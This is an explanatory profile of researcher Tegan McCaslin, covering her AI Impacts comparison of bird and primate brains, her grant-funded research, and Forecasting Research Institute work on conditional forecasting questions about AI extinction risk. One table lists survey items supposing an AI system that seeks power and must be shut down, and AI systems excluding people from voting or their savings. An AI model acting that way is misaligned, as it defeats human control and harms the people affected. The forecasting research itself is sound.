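# Tegan McCaslin: work at AI Impacts, at the Forecasting Research Institute and on AI evaluation reporting

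## AI Impacts and the comparison of bird and primate brains, to early 2019

Tegan McCaslin is a researcher who has worked on AI forecasting (estimating when AI systems will reach given abilities and what will follow) and on how developers report AI safety tests. In 2018 and early 2019 she worked at AI Impacts, a small research project on the future of AI, where she mainly studied animal brains. From 2019 to 2021 she did grant-funded independent forecasting research. She later worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which develops forecasting methods for high-stakes decisions. In August 2025 she was first author of the paper STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), which lists her as "Independent".

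Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts in 2014 to answer questions about the future of AI that bear on present decisions. According to AI Impacts, the project grew out of an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes by structured argument, and its founders turned to AI when they saw how little research there was on the risks. Grace, whose background is in philosophy, economics and human ecology, is the lead researcher. The project's questions include when human-level AI might arrive, how fast progress would be near that point and how much warning people would get. Its staff publish reference pages, which they intend to keep revising, and a blog with a lighter tone. Funding was modest when McCaslin was there. In *Occasional update July 5 2018*, Grace (2018) reported funding of $100,000 over two years from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, and $39,000 from another donor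 for specific research.

In the same update, Grace announced that McCaslin "is now working at AI Impacts" and was sending Grace long articles on neuroanatomy and genetics to review. No public source found so far gives McCaslin's education or the date she joined. Her earliest dated post for the project is from 30 March 2018. In the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report, a grant evaluator noted that she had spent several years among people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) and had "recently left AI Impacts". AI Impacts now lists her as a past contributor.

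### Why forecasters measured brains

In the March 2018 post, on the brain's wiring, McCaslin (2018) wrote that neuroscientists have had little reason to add up the length of the brain's fibers, because most of them are not trying to build an artificial one. Forecasters do have a reason. A machine that matched the brain's computation would still have to move information around inside itself, and the brain's wiring gives some idea of how hard that would be.

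McCaslin did the research, analysis and writing for *Transmitting fibers in the brain*, the AI Impacts reference page that accompanied the post. Christiano had proposed the question. She estimated that the brain contains roughly 850,000 km of axons and dendrites, the fibers that carry signals out of and into nerve cells. She calculated most of this by multiplying cell counts by typical lengths. The 50 billion granule cells of the cerebellum, at about 6.6 mm each, account for 330,000 km, and the 10.5 to 13.6 billion pyramidal cells of the cerebral cortex, at about 23 mm each, account for another 240,000 to 310,000 km. A second method for the cortex, based on the density of fibers in rodent tissue, gave at least 220,000 km, which is reassuringly close. She had only one method for estimating the long insulated fibers, at about 150,000 to 180,000 km, so she could not cross-check that figure.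 She also conceded that the lengths alone could not show how hard communication would be for computers in general.

The bird and primate study, which followed in February 2019, concerned the larger question of whether intelligence depends mainly on how much hardware a brain has or on a design that is hard to find. If hardware matters most, neuron count (the number of nerve cells, a rough measure of a brain's computing resources) should predict ability fairly well however the tissue is arranged. If design matters most, a brain with the wrong layout would do poorly however many neurons it had. For AI, the answer bears on whether working designs are common once there is enough computing power, or whether finding one is the bottleneck. In AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), McCaslin called the two families of explanation "More is Better"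 and "Structural Improvements". Both surely played some part in evolution, and the dispute is over how much of the difference between species each explains.

Studying primates alone cannot show how hard intelligence is to evolve. Humans are primates, and anyone able to ask the question must descend from a line in which intelligence did evolve. That line's success is therefore poor evidence that the process is easy, a point McCaslin took from the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. A separate lineage that reached similar abilities would be much better evidence. Birds are the only living non-mammals whose brains have a very different layout but match those of the smaller primates in neuron count.

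### Two kinds of cortex, four animals

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago. They inherited much of the lower brain from it, including the spinal cord, hindbrain and midbrain, and these parts remain similar, but the upper part of the forebrain diverged. In mammals most of it is neocortex, a six-layered sheet in which neurons also form vertical columns. The bird equivalent is the pallium, which McCaslin described in 2019 as having no layers or columns, with neurons grouped in clusters called nuclei. Anatomists have abandoned their long-held view that this tissue was an enlarged version of the basal ganglia, a structure beneath the cortex in mammals, and that birds therefore had no real cortex. Pyramidal cells, the most abundant type of neuron in mammalian cortex, are also common in the pallium.

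Birds have small, tightly packed neurons, probably because extra weight makes flight harder. In most mammals, neurons get larger as brains do, so the number of neurons grows more slowly than brain size. Primates are an exception, though their neurons are still larger than those of birds. Comparing animals by brain size would have confused differences in neuron density with differences in brain design, so McCaslin matched them by total number of neurons instead.

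| Animal | Genus | Neurons | Brain mass in small samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel monkey | *Saimiri* | 3.2 billion | 30.2 g |
| Blue and yellow macaw | *Ara* | 3.1 billion | 20.7 g |
| Grey parrot | *Psittacus* | 1.6 billion | 8.8 g |
| Owl monkey | *Aotus* | 1.5 billion | 15.7 g |

Only five primates had both a known neuron count and a counterpart among birds, and field reports were scarce for three of them (a galago, a marmoset and a mouse lemur). The rook, a member of the crow family, would have matched the owl monkey as well as the grey parrot did. McCaslin preferred the parrot because the two parrots are about as closely related to each other as the two monkeys are, with about 30 million years of separation in each pair.

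Using two sizes as well as two architectures made the test more informative. For example, if the small-brained monkey had outperformed the large-brained macaw, that would have been strong evidence that primate brains have a better design. But a factor of two is a modest gap. Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, and in AI Impacts' earlier analysis of laboratory tests on primates, a doubling was roughly the smallest difference that was reliably reflected in measured intelligence.

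### The survey

Psychologists have given primates many laboratory tests, but they have seldom given the same test to several bird species, and even less often to both birds and primates. So McCaslin looked at behavior in the wild instead. A 2011 study by Simon Reader and colleagues had set a precedent by counting published reports of tool use, social learning and similar behavior across primates. The counts for different behaviors correlated with one another, and they correlated at 0.7 with performance in the laboratory.

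McCaslin searched English-language journals for field observations of each genus that suggested learning, flexibility or problem-solving. She left out anything that involved training or contact with people, which excluded the well-known experiments with Alex, a grey parrot that learned to name objects and colors. She sorted the observations into eight domains and summarized each one briefly, without naming the animal or, where possible, revealing whether it was a bird or a primate. Participants rated the "cognitive complexity" of each behavior on a ten-point scale against the other animals' behavior in the same domain. McCaslin avoided the word "intelligence" because people tend to confuse it with rationality or with being well adapted. Participants then rated from one to five how much evidence about intelligence each domain contained, and she used these ratings to weight the scores.

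A pilot survey went to 12 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and to a panel of six: McCaslin, Grace, Christiano, Shulman, Finan Adamson and Chris Olah. McCaslin then cut the survey to four domains (tool use, navigation and shelter, social dynamics, and care of young) and gave it to 104 more workers. She kept the 77 who showed they understood the instructions. Those 77 and the panel of six appear to be the 83 participants reported in the study's summary.

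### What the participants judged

The table shows average differences in the final survey, in points on the ten-point scale. A positive number means the first animal of the pair scored higher, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. There was too little material on young owl monkeys to include them under care of young.

| Comparison | Tool use | Navigation and shelter | Social dynamics | Care of young |
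|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel monkey vs owl monkey | +3.7* | −0.5 | +0.6 | – |
| Macaw vs grey parrot | +3.6* | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Squirrel monkey vs macaw | +0.1 | +1.0* | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Owl monkey vs grey parrot | neither used tools | +1.0* | −0.9* | – |

The first two rows each compare a large brain with a small one of the same type, and tool use shows the largest difference in both. The last two each compare a monkey with a parrot that has a similar number of neurons. The monkeys scored higher on navigation and shelter and the parrots on social life, although the difference between the squirrel monkey and the macaw on social dynamics was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

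Weighting enlarges the role of tool use, because participants also thought it the most informative domain. They put its importance 1.0 point above navigation and shelter, 0.6 above social dynamics and 0.8 above care of young. Suppose, for illustration, that tool use scores 4 out of 5 for importance. Navigation and shelter then gets 3, and social dynamics 3.4. For the squirrel monkey against the owl monkey the weighted average difference is

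(4 × 3.7 − 3 × 0.5 + 3.4 × 0.6) ÷ (4 + 3 + 3.4) ≈ 1.5 points.

A plain average would give 1.3. Starting from 3 or 5 instead of 4 hardly changes the answer, but leaving out tool use cuts the squirrel monkey's lead to less than 0.1. The same calculation for the two parrots puts the macaw about 1.0 point ahead with tool use and about 0.1 behind without it. Monkeys and parrots with similar neuron counts differ by no more than 0.1 point, because the opposite results on navigation and social life cancel out.

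The six-person panel, working from the longer pilot version, ranked the animals similarly. It placed the squirrel monkey first with the macaw close behind, then the grey parrot, and the owl monkey last. But the panel put play among the most important domains of evidence, while the online workers in the pilot found it so uninformative that McCaslin dropped it as a separate category.

### How much the result can bear

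Nearly all of the difference between large and small brains comes from tool use, so the result depends on the quality of the tool-use data. McCaslin found no report of a wild owl monkey or grey parrot using a tool, and she followed the convention that tool use is absent until someone observes it. That convention is risky when observers have watched some animals much more than others. Squirrel monkeys had the largest literature of the four, and a large share of the grey parrot material came from two sources by one author. Grey parrots do use tools around people, so they must have some capacity for it. McCaslin acknowledged all of this. She suggested that both small-brained genera may be warier of unfamiliar objects, told readers they could treat the two scores as lower bounds, and granted that comparing a behavior with its absence may have inflated the gap. Her best reply to the concern about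 uneven coverage was the macaw, which was also poorly studied in the wild but had good evidence of spontaneous tool use, though this is evidence from only one genus.

The participants were not experts in animal behavior or intelligence. In her blog post on the study, *Primates vs birds*, McCaslin (2019) wrote that she was pleasantly surprised that "a bunch of random people" had more or less agreed, and that she had not validated the method against anything. She defended it by citing studies of how well people judge one another's intelligence. Spouses' ratings correlate with test scores at about 0.6, acquaintances' at 0.3, and those of strangers who have watched a short video of the person reading aloud at 0.38. She expected ratings of animals to be somewhat worse, because people judging other people have a familiar standard of comparison and can pick up on status, which reflects many others'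 judgments. She could not test this because there was too little laboratory data on the four species, so she proposed trying the survey on animals whose relative intelligence is better known, such as humans and chimpanzees.

Agreement of that kind is weak support, because people may share the belief that using tools is clever, and the survey would record that belief whether or not tool use is a good guide to a parrot's intelligence. Mares, Navarrete and colleagues criticize comparative research for treating the cognition of great apes and humans as the benchmark, and tool use is a major part of that benchmark. McCaslin also knew which animal was which when she wrote the summaries, so hiding the names from participants could not remove any slant in the writing. A reviewer defends the study more modestly, noting that people usually estimate how far AI is from human-level ability by looking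 at a few systems and relying on intuition, and that a structured survey improves on this.

The comparison covered only four genera, which differ in diet, habitat and much else besides neuron count, and McCaslin accepted that the sample did not allow strong conclusions about the separate contributions of neuron count and architecture. She wanted to see crows and Old World monkeys compared next. She also pointed out that no bird brain has grown beyond the range of the smaller primates. This may be due to the need to fly, the lack of a suitable niche, or chance, but the pallium may also have a limit on its growth that neocortex does not. Birds and mammals also share their lower brain structures, and one of those might be essential in both. She cited octopuses as evidence against this, since they are capable animals with none of those structures.

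### What later research adds

Since 2019, researchers have done some of the direct testing that the survey lacked. *Why birds are smart*, a March 2024 opinion article by Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, draws on two reviews, one covering eight cognitive domains and the other 28. Both concluded that crows and parrots perform at a level similar to non-human primates. Young ravens given a test battery designed for primates did as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on everything except spatial skills. This is much stronger evidence than a survey of online workers, and it supports McCaslin's finding that primates have no general advantage over birds.

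It gives less support to neuron count as the explanation. A kea, a New Zealand parrot, has about 1.28 billion neurons in its pallium and a raven has 1.2 billion, whereas a chimpanzee has 7.4 billion in the corresponding tissue. If the birds do match the ape, something other than total neuron count must explain it. Güntürkün and colleagues suggest that neurons in associative areas, which lie between the senses and movement, matter most, and that crows have roughly as many of these as a chimpanzee has in its prefrontal cortex. They admit the comparison is not entirely fair, since chimpanzees also have associative neurons outside the prefrontal cortex.

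The same figures show a problem with matching animals on total neurons. About 62% of a parrot's neurons are in the pallium, while primates have an average of 19% in the cortex and most of the rest in the cerebellum. A parrot with the same total as a monkey therefore probably has considerably more neurons in the part of the brain most relevant to flexible thinking. McCaslin knew that birds concentrate their neurons there, and discussed whether the mammalian cerebellum might have taken on cognitive work. If it has not, her tie between monkeys and parrots would mean that monkeys got more out of each cortical neuron. The comparison of ravens and chimpanzees points the other way. The evidence is mixed, and whether birds and primates are equal per neuron depends a good deal on which neurons one counts.

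McCaslin thought bird neurons probably use about as much energy as mammalian ones, but later measurements in pigeons found that they use a third as much, which helps explain how a small bird can sustain so many. Researchers have also found layer-like and column-like circuits in sensory parts of the pallium, so the contrast between layered and unlayered tissue was too sharp. To the extent that birds independently evolved cortex-like circuits, their success is weaker evidence about how widely working designs can differ.

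### The conclusion drawn and the one declined

McCaslin concluded from the study that the idea of a special primate brain "doesn't really hold water", a conclusion that has held up well. The study also suggested to McCaslin that evolution had achieved a lot by "just throwing more neurons at the problem", with less fine-tuning of brains of a given size than one might expect. This idea fits comparisons within a group of related animals better than comparisons across groups. Among 111 bird species, the number of pallial neurons is the best predictor of complex cognition that researchers have found. But *The relationship between cognition and brain size or neuron number* (2023), a review, reports very noisy correlations and extreme differences between branches of the animal kingdom.

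McCaslin wrote that even definite proof that macaws and squirrel monkeys are smarter than grey parrots and owl monkeys would not show that the space of possible brain designs is full of workable ones, or that birds and primates have identical ability per neuron. Two successes show that more than one arrangement works, but not how many others would have failed.

In March 2019 Scott Alexander discussed the study in *Neurons And Intelligence*, a post on the widely read blog Slate Star Codex. He drew two lessons for AI from it and from related work on neuron counts: that engineers have no particular reason to copy the columns of the primate cortex, and that AI systems which work the way animal brains do should gain ability "linearly-ish" with computing power. McCaslin had not proposed a curve relating the two, and data from four genera, all with between 1.5 and 3.2 billion neurons, cannot establish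 its shape.

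## Independent research on grants, 2019 to 2021

By spring 2019 McCaslin had left AI Impacts and was looking for work as a researcher. No public source found so far explains why she left. The Long-Term Future Fund, a part of Effective Altruism Funds that supports work meant to improve the long-run future, then gave her three grants for independent research, totaling $150,401. It paid $30,000 in March 2019, $40,000 in November 2019 and $80,401 in April 2021. The fund's managers publish their reasons for each grant, often with their doubts, and these reports are the main public record of McCaslin's work in those years.

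### Time to find a place

McCaslin argued in her first application that few people worked full-time on AI strategy questions with no immediate use in policy. She saw room for research on existential risk from AI that was neither technical safety work nor governance. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) printed her list of projects she might take up:

- whether AI abilities develop along the same path as abilities did in biological evolution
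- how tractable long-term forecasting is
- how much computation evolution used to produce intelligence
- how AI systems compare with insects
- what people outside a few often-cited names think about when advanced AI will arrive

She planned to come up with more ideas, spend several hours testing each one, and then choose among them based on how important, tractable and neglected they were. She was also looking for a senior strategy researcher to work with or under, and expected that person's interests to influence her choice.

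Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, gave two reasons for the decision in its April 2019 report. First, an equally skilled outsider would need a few years to understand the network of people working on existential risk and earn their trust, so it was cheaper to help McCaslin, who already belonged to it, find a new place there. Second, organizations in the field had paid low salaries for years. People whose jobs there did not work out often had little to live on while they looked for the next one, and had to put short-term income ahead of research and learning. Habryka wanted McCaslin to have enough money to do solo research and try out at several organizations.

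He had read only a little of her research. He found it thorough and was excited by the method of one post, but he wrote that this brief assessment "was not the reason why I recommended this grant". If she asked in six months for more money for solo work, he would first want to read much more of her research and talk with her about how she had chosen her questions and how exactly they related to forecasting progress in AI.

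The grant is therefore weak evidence of the research's quality, and Habryka did not present it as strong evidence. His first argument also favors people already in the network over equally able people outside it, who may need the savings just as much.

### The two drafts

The second grant came eight months after the first, and Habryka (2019) described it as largely a continuation. McCaslin had since worked with other researchers he trusted, and the fund had received enough positive testimonials to make him comfortable. She had also sent early drafts on two subjects, both of which he thought were promising. One draft compared evolution with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors. The other concerned technological forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Habryka wrote that she planned to publish the work on evolution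 soon.

The fund had little time to write reports for that round, and his explanation was only four sentences long. It did not address the questions he had raised in April about her choice of topics, so it is unclear how closely he looked into them.

No published version of either draft is known, and the only public descriptions of them are in the fund's reports. The description of the forecasting draft is one sentence long. Its subject matches the second project on McCaslin's 2019 list and is hard to study, because a researcher must either wait a decade to see how forecasts turn out or find old ones that were precise enough to score. Habryka did not mention which approach she took or what she found.

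Daniel Eth, who evaluated McCaslin's third application, skimmed the evolution draft and described two of its questions, but not her answers, in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report. She was comparing how efficiently evolution and deep learning improve cognitive abilities. She was also asking whether tasks fall in roughly the same order of difficulty for both.

### Evolution as a yardstick for AI

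Forecasters care about the efficiency question because evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence. If they could estimate how much computation it took, they might have a rough ceiling on what AI developers would need. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used this idea in an influential report on when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her "evolution anchor" is an estimate of all the computation that animals' nerve cells have ever done. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the calculation:

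10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals alive at a time × 10⁴ operations per second per animal = 10⁴¹ operations.

The first figure is the time since the first neurons, about a billion years. (A billion years is closer to 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, but a factor of three hardly matters in such a rough estimate.) The last figure is roughly the computing rate of a nematode worm, used to represent the average ancestor. Cotra used six such anchors and gave this one a weight of 10%.

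The total works as a ceiling only if the methods people design are at least as efficient as natural selection, and McCaslin's draft was directly relevant to that assumption. AI developers might need more than 10⁴¹ operations if evolution were much more efficient than their methods, while the ceiling would be too high to be of much use if evolution were much less efficient. One critic, Marius Hobbhahn, took the second view and cut the anchor's weight to 3%.

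The question about order matters for predicting which abilities AI systems will gain next. If the same abilities are hard to produce through deep learning and through evolution, the order in which they appeared in animals gives some idea of what to expect. Otherwise, knowing that a system matches an insect at some task is little help in estimating how far it is from matching a mouse.

McCaslin remained interested in the subject after the grants ended. Epoch (2023), a research group that studies trends in AI, listed her as a mentor in a summer program it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, where she then worked. In that program, McCaslin mentored Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt, who spent about ten hours a week for two months on their report. The report takes up the third project on her 2019 list, but it is not a version of her draft.

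Much of it concerns an objection to Cotra's estimate, which counts the computation in animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Anyone rerunning evolution on a computer would need both. Critics' estimates of the extra computation differ widely. Nuño Sempere's figures run from about 5 × 10²⁷ operations to at least 4 × 10²⁹, which is negligible beside Cotra's 10⁴¹. Another critic, who assumed a simulation of the whole Earth down to its molecules, arrived at 10⁶⁰.

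Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 20 hours trying to improve on Sempere's figures and gave up. A simpler world might take little enough computation to simulate, but the estimate would then rest on speculation about what evolution could have produced with less, and the anchor's appeal is that it starts from what evolution did. Their best guess for an upper bound, based on energy use, was about 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations. That is a fifth of Cotra's figure, a small change given that some of the inputs are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. They also thought Cotra's whole approach had become less informative over the previous two years, because forecasters could now extrapolate from the progress of actual AI systems.

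### The assessment of 2021

Eth was a guest manager, one of several the fund had brought in temporarily under close supervision. McCaslin had applied to continue independent research on AI strategy and on when advanced AI might arrive, and Eth's write-up does not specify a new project. He supported the grant mainly because of her earlier work, which makes his assessment the most substantial of the three.

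He named the evolution draft and the comparison of bird and primate brains as the two main outputs from the earlier grants. The bird and primate study came out the month before the fund paid the first grant, so unless McCaslin did further work on it afterwards, the evolution draft is the only output he named that belongs to the grant period. He did not mention the draft on long-range forecasts.

Eth thought the research questions were "very ambitious (in a good way)" and unlikely to get much attention from universities. They required subjective judgments based on very little data, which many academics would dismiss as speculative, and few people had the right knowledge of both biology and AI to attempt them. Effective altruists had also done little work on what evolution could reveal about AI. He judged that McCaslin handled the subjective parts well, that her evidence largely supported her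 conclusions and that she understood the limits of her work.

His main criticism was that both projects had "very few data points". He accepted that data were scarce, but he expected that more existed and would be worth the effort to find. He may have been right, although independent cases are hard to find in evolution. Related species often inherit an ability from a common ancestor, so adding ten more monkey species to a comparison does not add ten independent cases.

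Eth had more general doubts about whether working alone suited her. He thought independent researchers can drift from the questions their field cares about, though he saw no sign of this in McCaslin's case. They also tend to get too little feedback, and their work is less likely to reach the people who could use it. Adam Gleave, another manager in the same round, set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because he thought it hard to be productive in isolation. When he recommended a grant to a different researcher, he was reassured that the researcher would get about an hour of informal mentoring a week. Eth mentioned no such arrangement for McCaslin. She had shown some unfinished work to senior researchers, and Eth suggested that she post more of it publicly, for example on the Effective Altruism Forum.

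He believed her research had received less attention than its quality deserved, and that many people who would find it useful did not know about it. In November 2019, Habryka had expected the work on evolution to be published soon, but it was still a draft when Eth read it.

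## The Forecasting Research Institute and questions about distant risks

McCaslin's next known position was at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Its co-founder and chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies what makes forecasts accurate. She co-wrote FRI's 2023 report on a large forecasting tournament with ten others, including Tetlock, Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Josh Rosenberg of FRI. She was also first author of *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a report about how to choose forecasting questions. Her eight co-authors included the same three people, and the title page lists her affiliation as FRI. The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023, and she conducted 11 of its 24 interviews. No public source found so far gives her job title, the dates she started and left, or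 her part in the tournament.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). Its 169 participants were either superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, or experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI designed the stages to reward both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

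Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI, and that neither group materially changed the other's views over the four months.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. FRI scored the forecasts on those questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). The largest surprises concerned AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

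| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better here, but the four results are closely related, so anyone who underrated language models in 2022 was likely to miss all of them. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. For example, the experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple rules that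 assumed no change or extended the current trend.

FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. A good record on questions about 2024 therefore gives little reason to prefer one person's forecasts for 2100 to another's.

### From 2100 back to 2030

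Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks, because feedback on accuracy is slow and it is hard to find nearer events that stand in for the distant outcome. McCaslin had drafted work on long-range forecasts by the time of her second grant. At FRI, she and her colleagues looked for such nearer events.

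Their method was the conditional tree, a branching set of forecasting questions chosen because their answers would most change a forecast of a distant outcome. They tried it on one outcome, human extinction caused by AI by 2100, which they defined as the world's population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause.

The 24 interviews lasted about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the probability of extinction, then brainstormed events that were at least 10% likely to happen by 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. They chose the best of these events, estimated how much the risk would rise if it happened, and then repeated the exercise for 2050 and 2070. People who expected faster progress in AI could pick earlier years. FRI promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions. Interviewees still tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events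 rather than milder, more probable ones, and the interviewers thought their own technique might have encouraged this.

Twenty-one of the interviewees were experts whom FRI found through its funders and its own network, and most had experience in AI safety or governance. Thirteen of the experts put the risk above 10% and only one put it below 1%, whereas the median expert in the tournament had said 3%. FRI added three superforecasters to include some less worried people.

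Most of the interviewees' ideas were too vague to judge later whether they had come true. McCaslin and seven others rewrote them with exact conditions and adjusted thresholds that would have made the answer too predictable. One resulting question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, freeze assets belonging to at least 1% of the population for over a year, or restrict movement, internet access, housing or jobs on a similar scale.

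This produced 75 questions, too many for anyone to consider carefully. Eight superforecasters therefore gave estimates at about a minute per question, and five FRI staff and collaborators who knew the worried experts well ranked the questions on their behalf. The team used the results to make a shortlist. The same superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and 11 experts each answered three or six of them.

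### The value of an answer

A question is useful if its answer would change the forecast, so FRI scored each question by how much a forecaster should expect their forecast to change after learning the answer.

Here is an invented example. A forecaster gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. She puts the risk of extinction at 13% if it happens and 3% if it does not. Her overall risk is

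0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%.

Once she learns the answer, she will move from 5% to either 13% or 3%. FRI measures each move by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a move from an old probability p to a new probability r, it is

D(r, p) = r log₂(r/p) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − r)/(1 − p)).

The value of information is the average of the two moves, weighted by how likely each is:

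0.2 × D(0.13, 0.05) + 0.8 × D(0.03, 0.05) = 0.2 × 0.0688 + 0.8 × 0.0070 ≈ 0.0194 bits.

Learning whether extinction will happen would be worth 0.286 bits to her if she starts at 5%. Nothing else she could learn would be worth more, so the question scores about 6.8% of the maximum. FRI reports this percentage because someone nearly certain that extinction will not happen has little uncertainty to remove, so every question would get a tiny raw score from that person.

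A question's usefulness depends as much on how likely the event is as on how far it would shift the forecast. If the same forecaster thought an event had a 1% chance of happening and would raise the risk tenfold to 50%, the question would achieve only about 4.3%, because she will probably learn that the event did not happen.

The score depends entirely on the forecaster's own beliefs, since it measures what would change her mind. A forecaster who is badly mistaken about AI can therefore give a high score to a question that reveals nothing about the real danger.

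### What the two groups wanted to know

In the main survey, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25% on average and the experts put it at 16.8%. The table gives each group's average score, as a percentage of the maximum, for seven of the questions. The last question came from Metaculus, a public forecasting website.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
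| AI causes over a million deaths that nobody intended, and the world responds ineffectively | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, their savings, travel or other parts of normal life | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be practical and fairly cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
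| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both highly capable across many subjects and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| An AI system outscores at least two of three graduate students in a broad test | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The superforecasters tended to value questions about visible harm. The experts also valued questions about alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. If no capable, aligned system existed by 2070, the experts would raise their estimates of the risk by half on average, but the superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this outcome as a sign that no highly capable system of any kind would exist.

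The experts expected the later questions to be far more informative, scoring them at an average of 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for those resolving by 2030. This is a problem for a method meant to shorten the wait for evidence, because the experts' estimates imply that most of what would change their minds will not be known until the middle of the century or later.

Seven of the superforecasters completed a full tree by estimating the risk for all sixteen combinations of answers to four questions. If AI-related deaths on the scale in the table and cheap extinction-level pathogens both occurred, their average estimate would rise from 0.94% to 6.21%. If neither occurred, it would fall by about half. The starting figure is higher than 0.25% because two of the seven had raised their overall estimates since the main survey, one from 1% to 4.2%.

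### The comparison with popular questions

To test whether this work produced better questions, FRI compared 13 of its own with 10 popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a public prediction market. The superforecasters rated both sets, and nine of FRI's 13 questions scored higher than all 10 popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, FRI's were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among those resolving later, FRI's were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

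A few extreme answers account for much of this. The question about AI systems shutting people out of normal life averaged 3.55% because one superforecaster's answers gave it 25%. This person thought the event had a 0.5% chance of happening, but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Half of this person's total risk therefore lay in futures where the event happens. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. One person's answers also produced the high score for the question about a million deaths. McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers because, in a small group, an apparent outlier may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is a fair reason, but it does not make the averages more reliable.

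The comparison also favored FRI's questions because the superforecasters who rated them had helped choose the shortlist, while the other set was chosen for popularity. As a check on the filtering, the team had included two questions picked at random from the bottom half of its own set. They scored 0.02% and 0.26%, much like the popular questions, which ranged from 0.00% to 0.28%. Two questions are very few, but their scores suggest that without filtering, the interview questions might have shown a much smaller advantage.

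McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that users of these websites mostly choose questions they find interesting in themselves, so it is not surprising that a deliberate search for informative questions did better. They argue that the result is still useful to people who want forecasts for planning.

The interviews did bring up subjects that the public had neglected. Questions about alignment made up 20% of FRI's set and 12% of the websites' questions, while questions about harm from AI made up 20% and 7%, respectively. McCaslin compared 31 of the interviewees' ideas about alignment with the websites' questions and judged that only two were already fully or mostly covered. She made this judgment alone, and she had worked on the interviews and the questions herself.

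### Unstable answers and tired experts

The superforecasters had rated most of the questions twice, about two months apart, taking one minute the first time and 20 minutes the second. For questions resolving by 2030, their two sets of scores had almost no correlation (0.03). The person who gave 25% to the question about AI shutting people out of normal life had given it 1.8% in the quick round. The same person's answer to the question about pathogens fell from 43% to 1.2%. Of these two questions, only the one about pathogens was reworded between rounds.

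For the later questions the correlation was 0.99, probably in large part because one question, about a million deaths, scored very high in both rounds. Scores for the lower-rated questions agreed much less. It is also unclear how much of the poor agreement on the 2030 questions came from haste in the first round and how much from a lack of settled opinions.

Many participants struggled to estimate the probability of one event on the assumption that another had happened. Their first answers often broke the rules of probability. For example, if a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and puts the risk at 13% if it happens, the overall risk must be at least 6.5%, so an overall estimate of 5% is inconsistent. The survey flagged such errors and prompted people to revise their answers. Consistent estimates can still be inaccurate, and there has been little research on how accurate conditional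 forecasts are. McCaslin and colleagues propose going back to the participants once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their estimates as they said they would.

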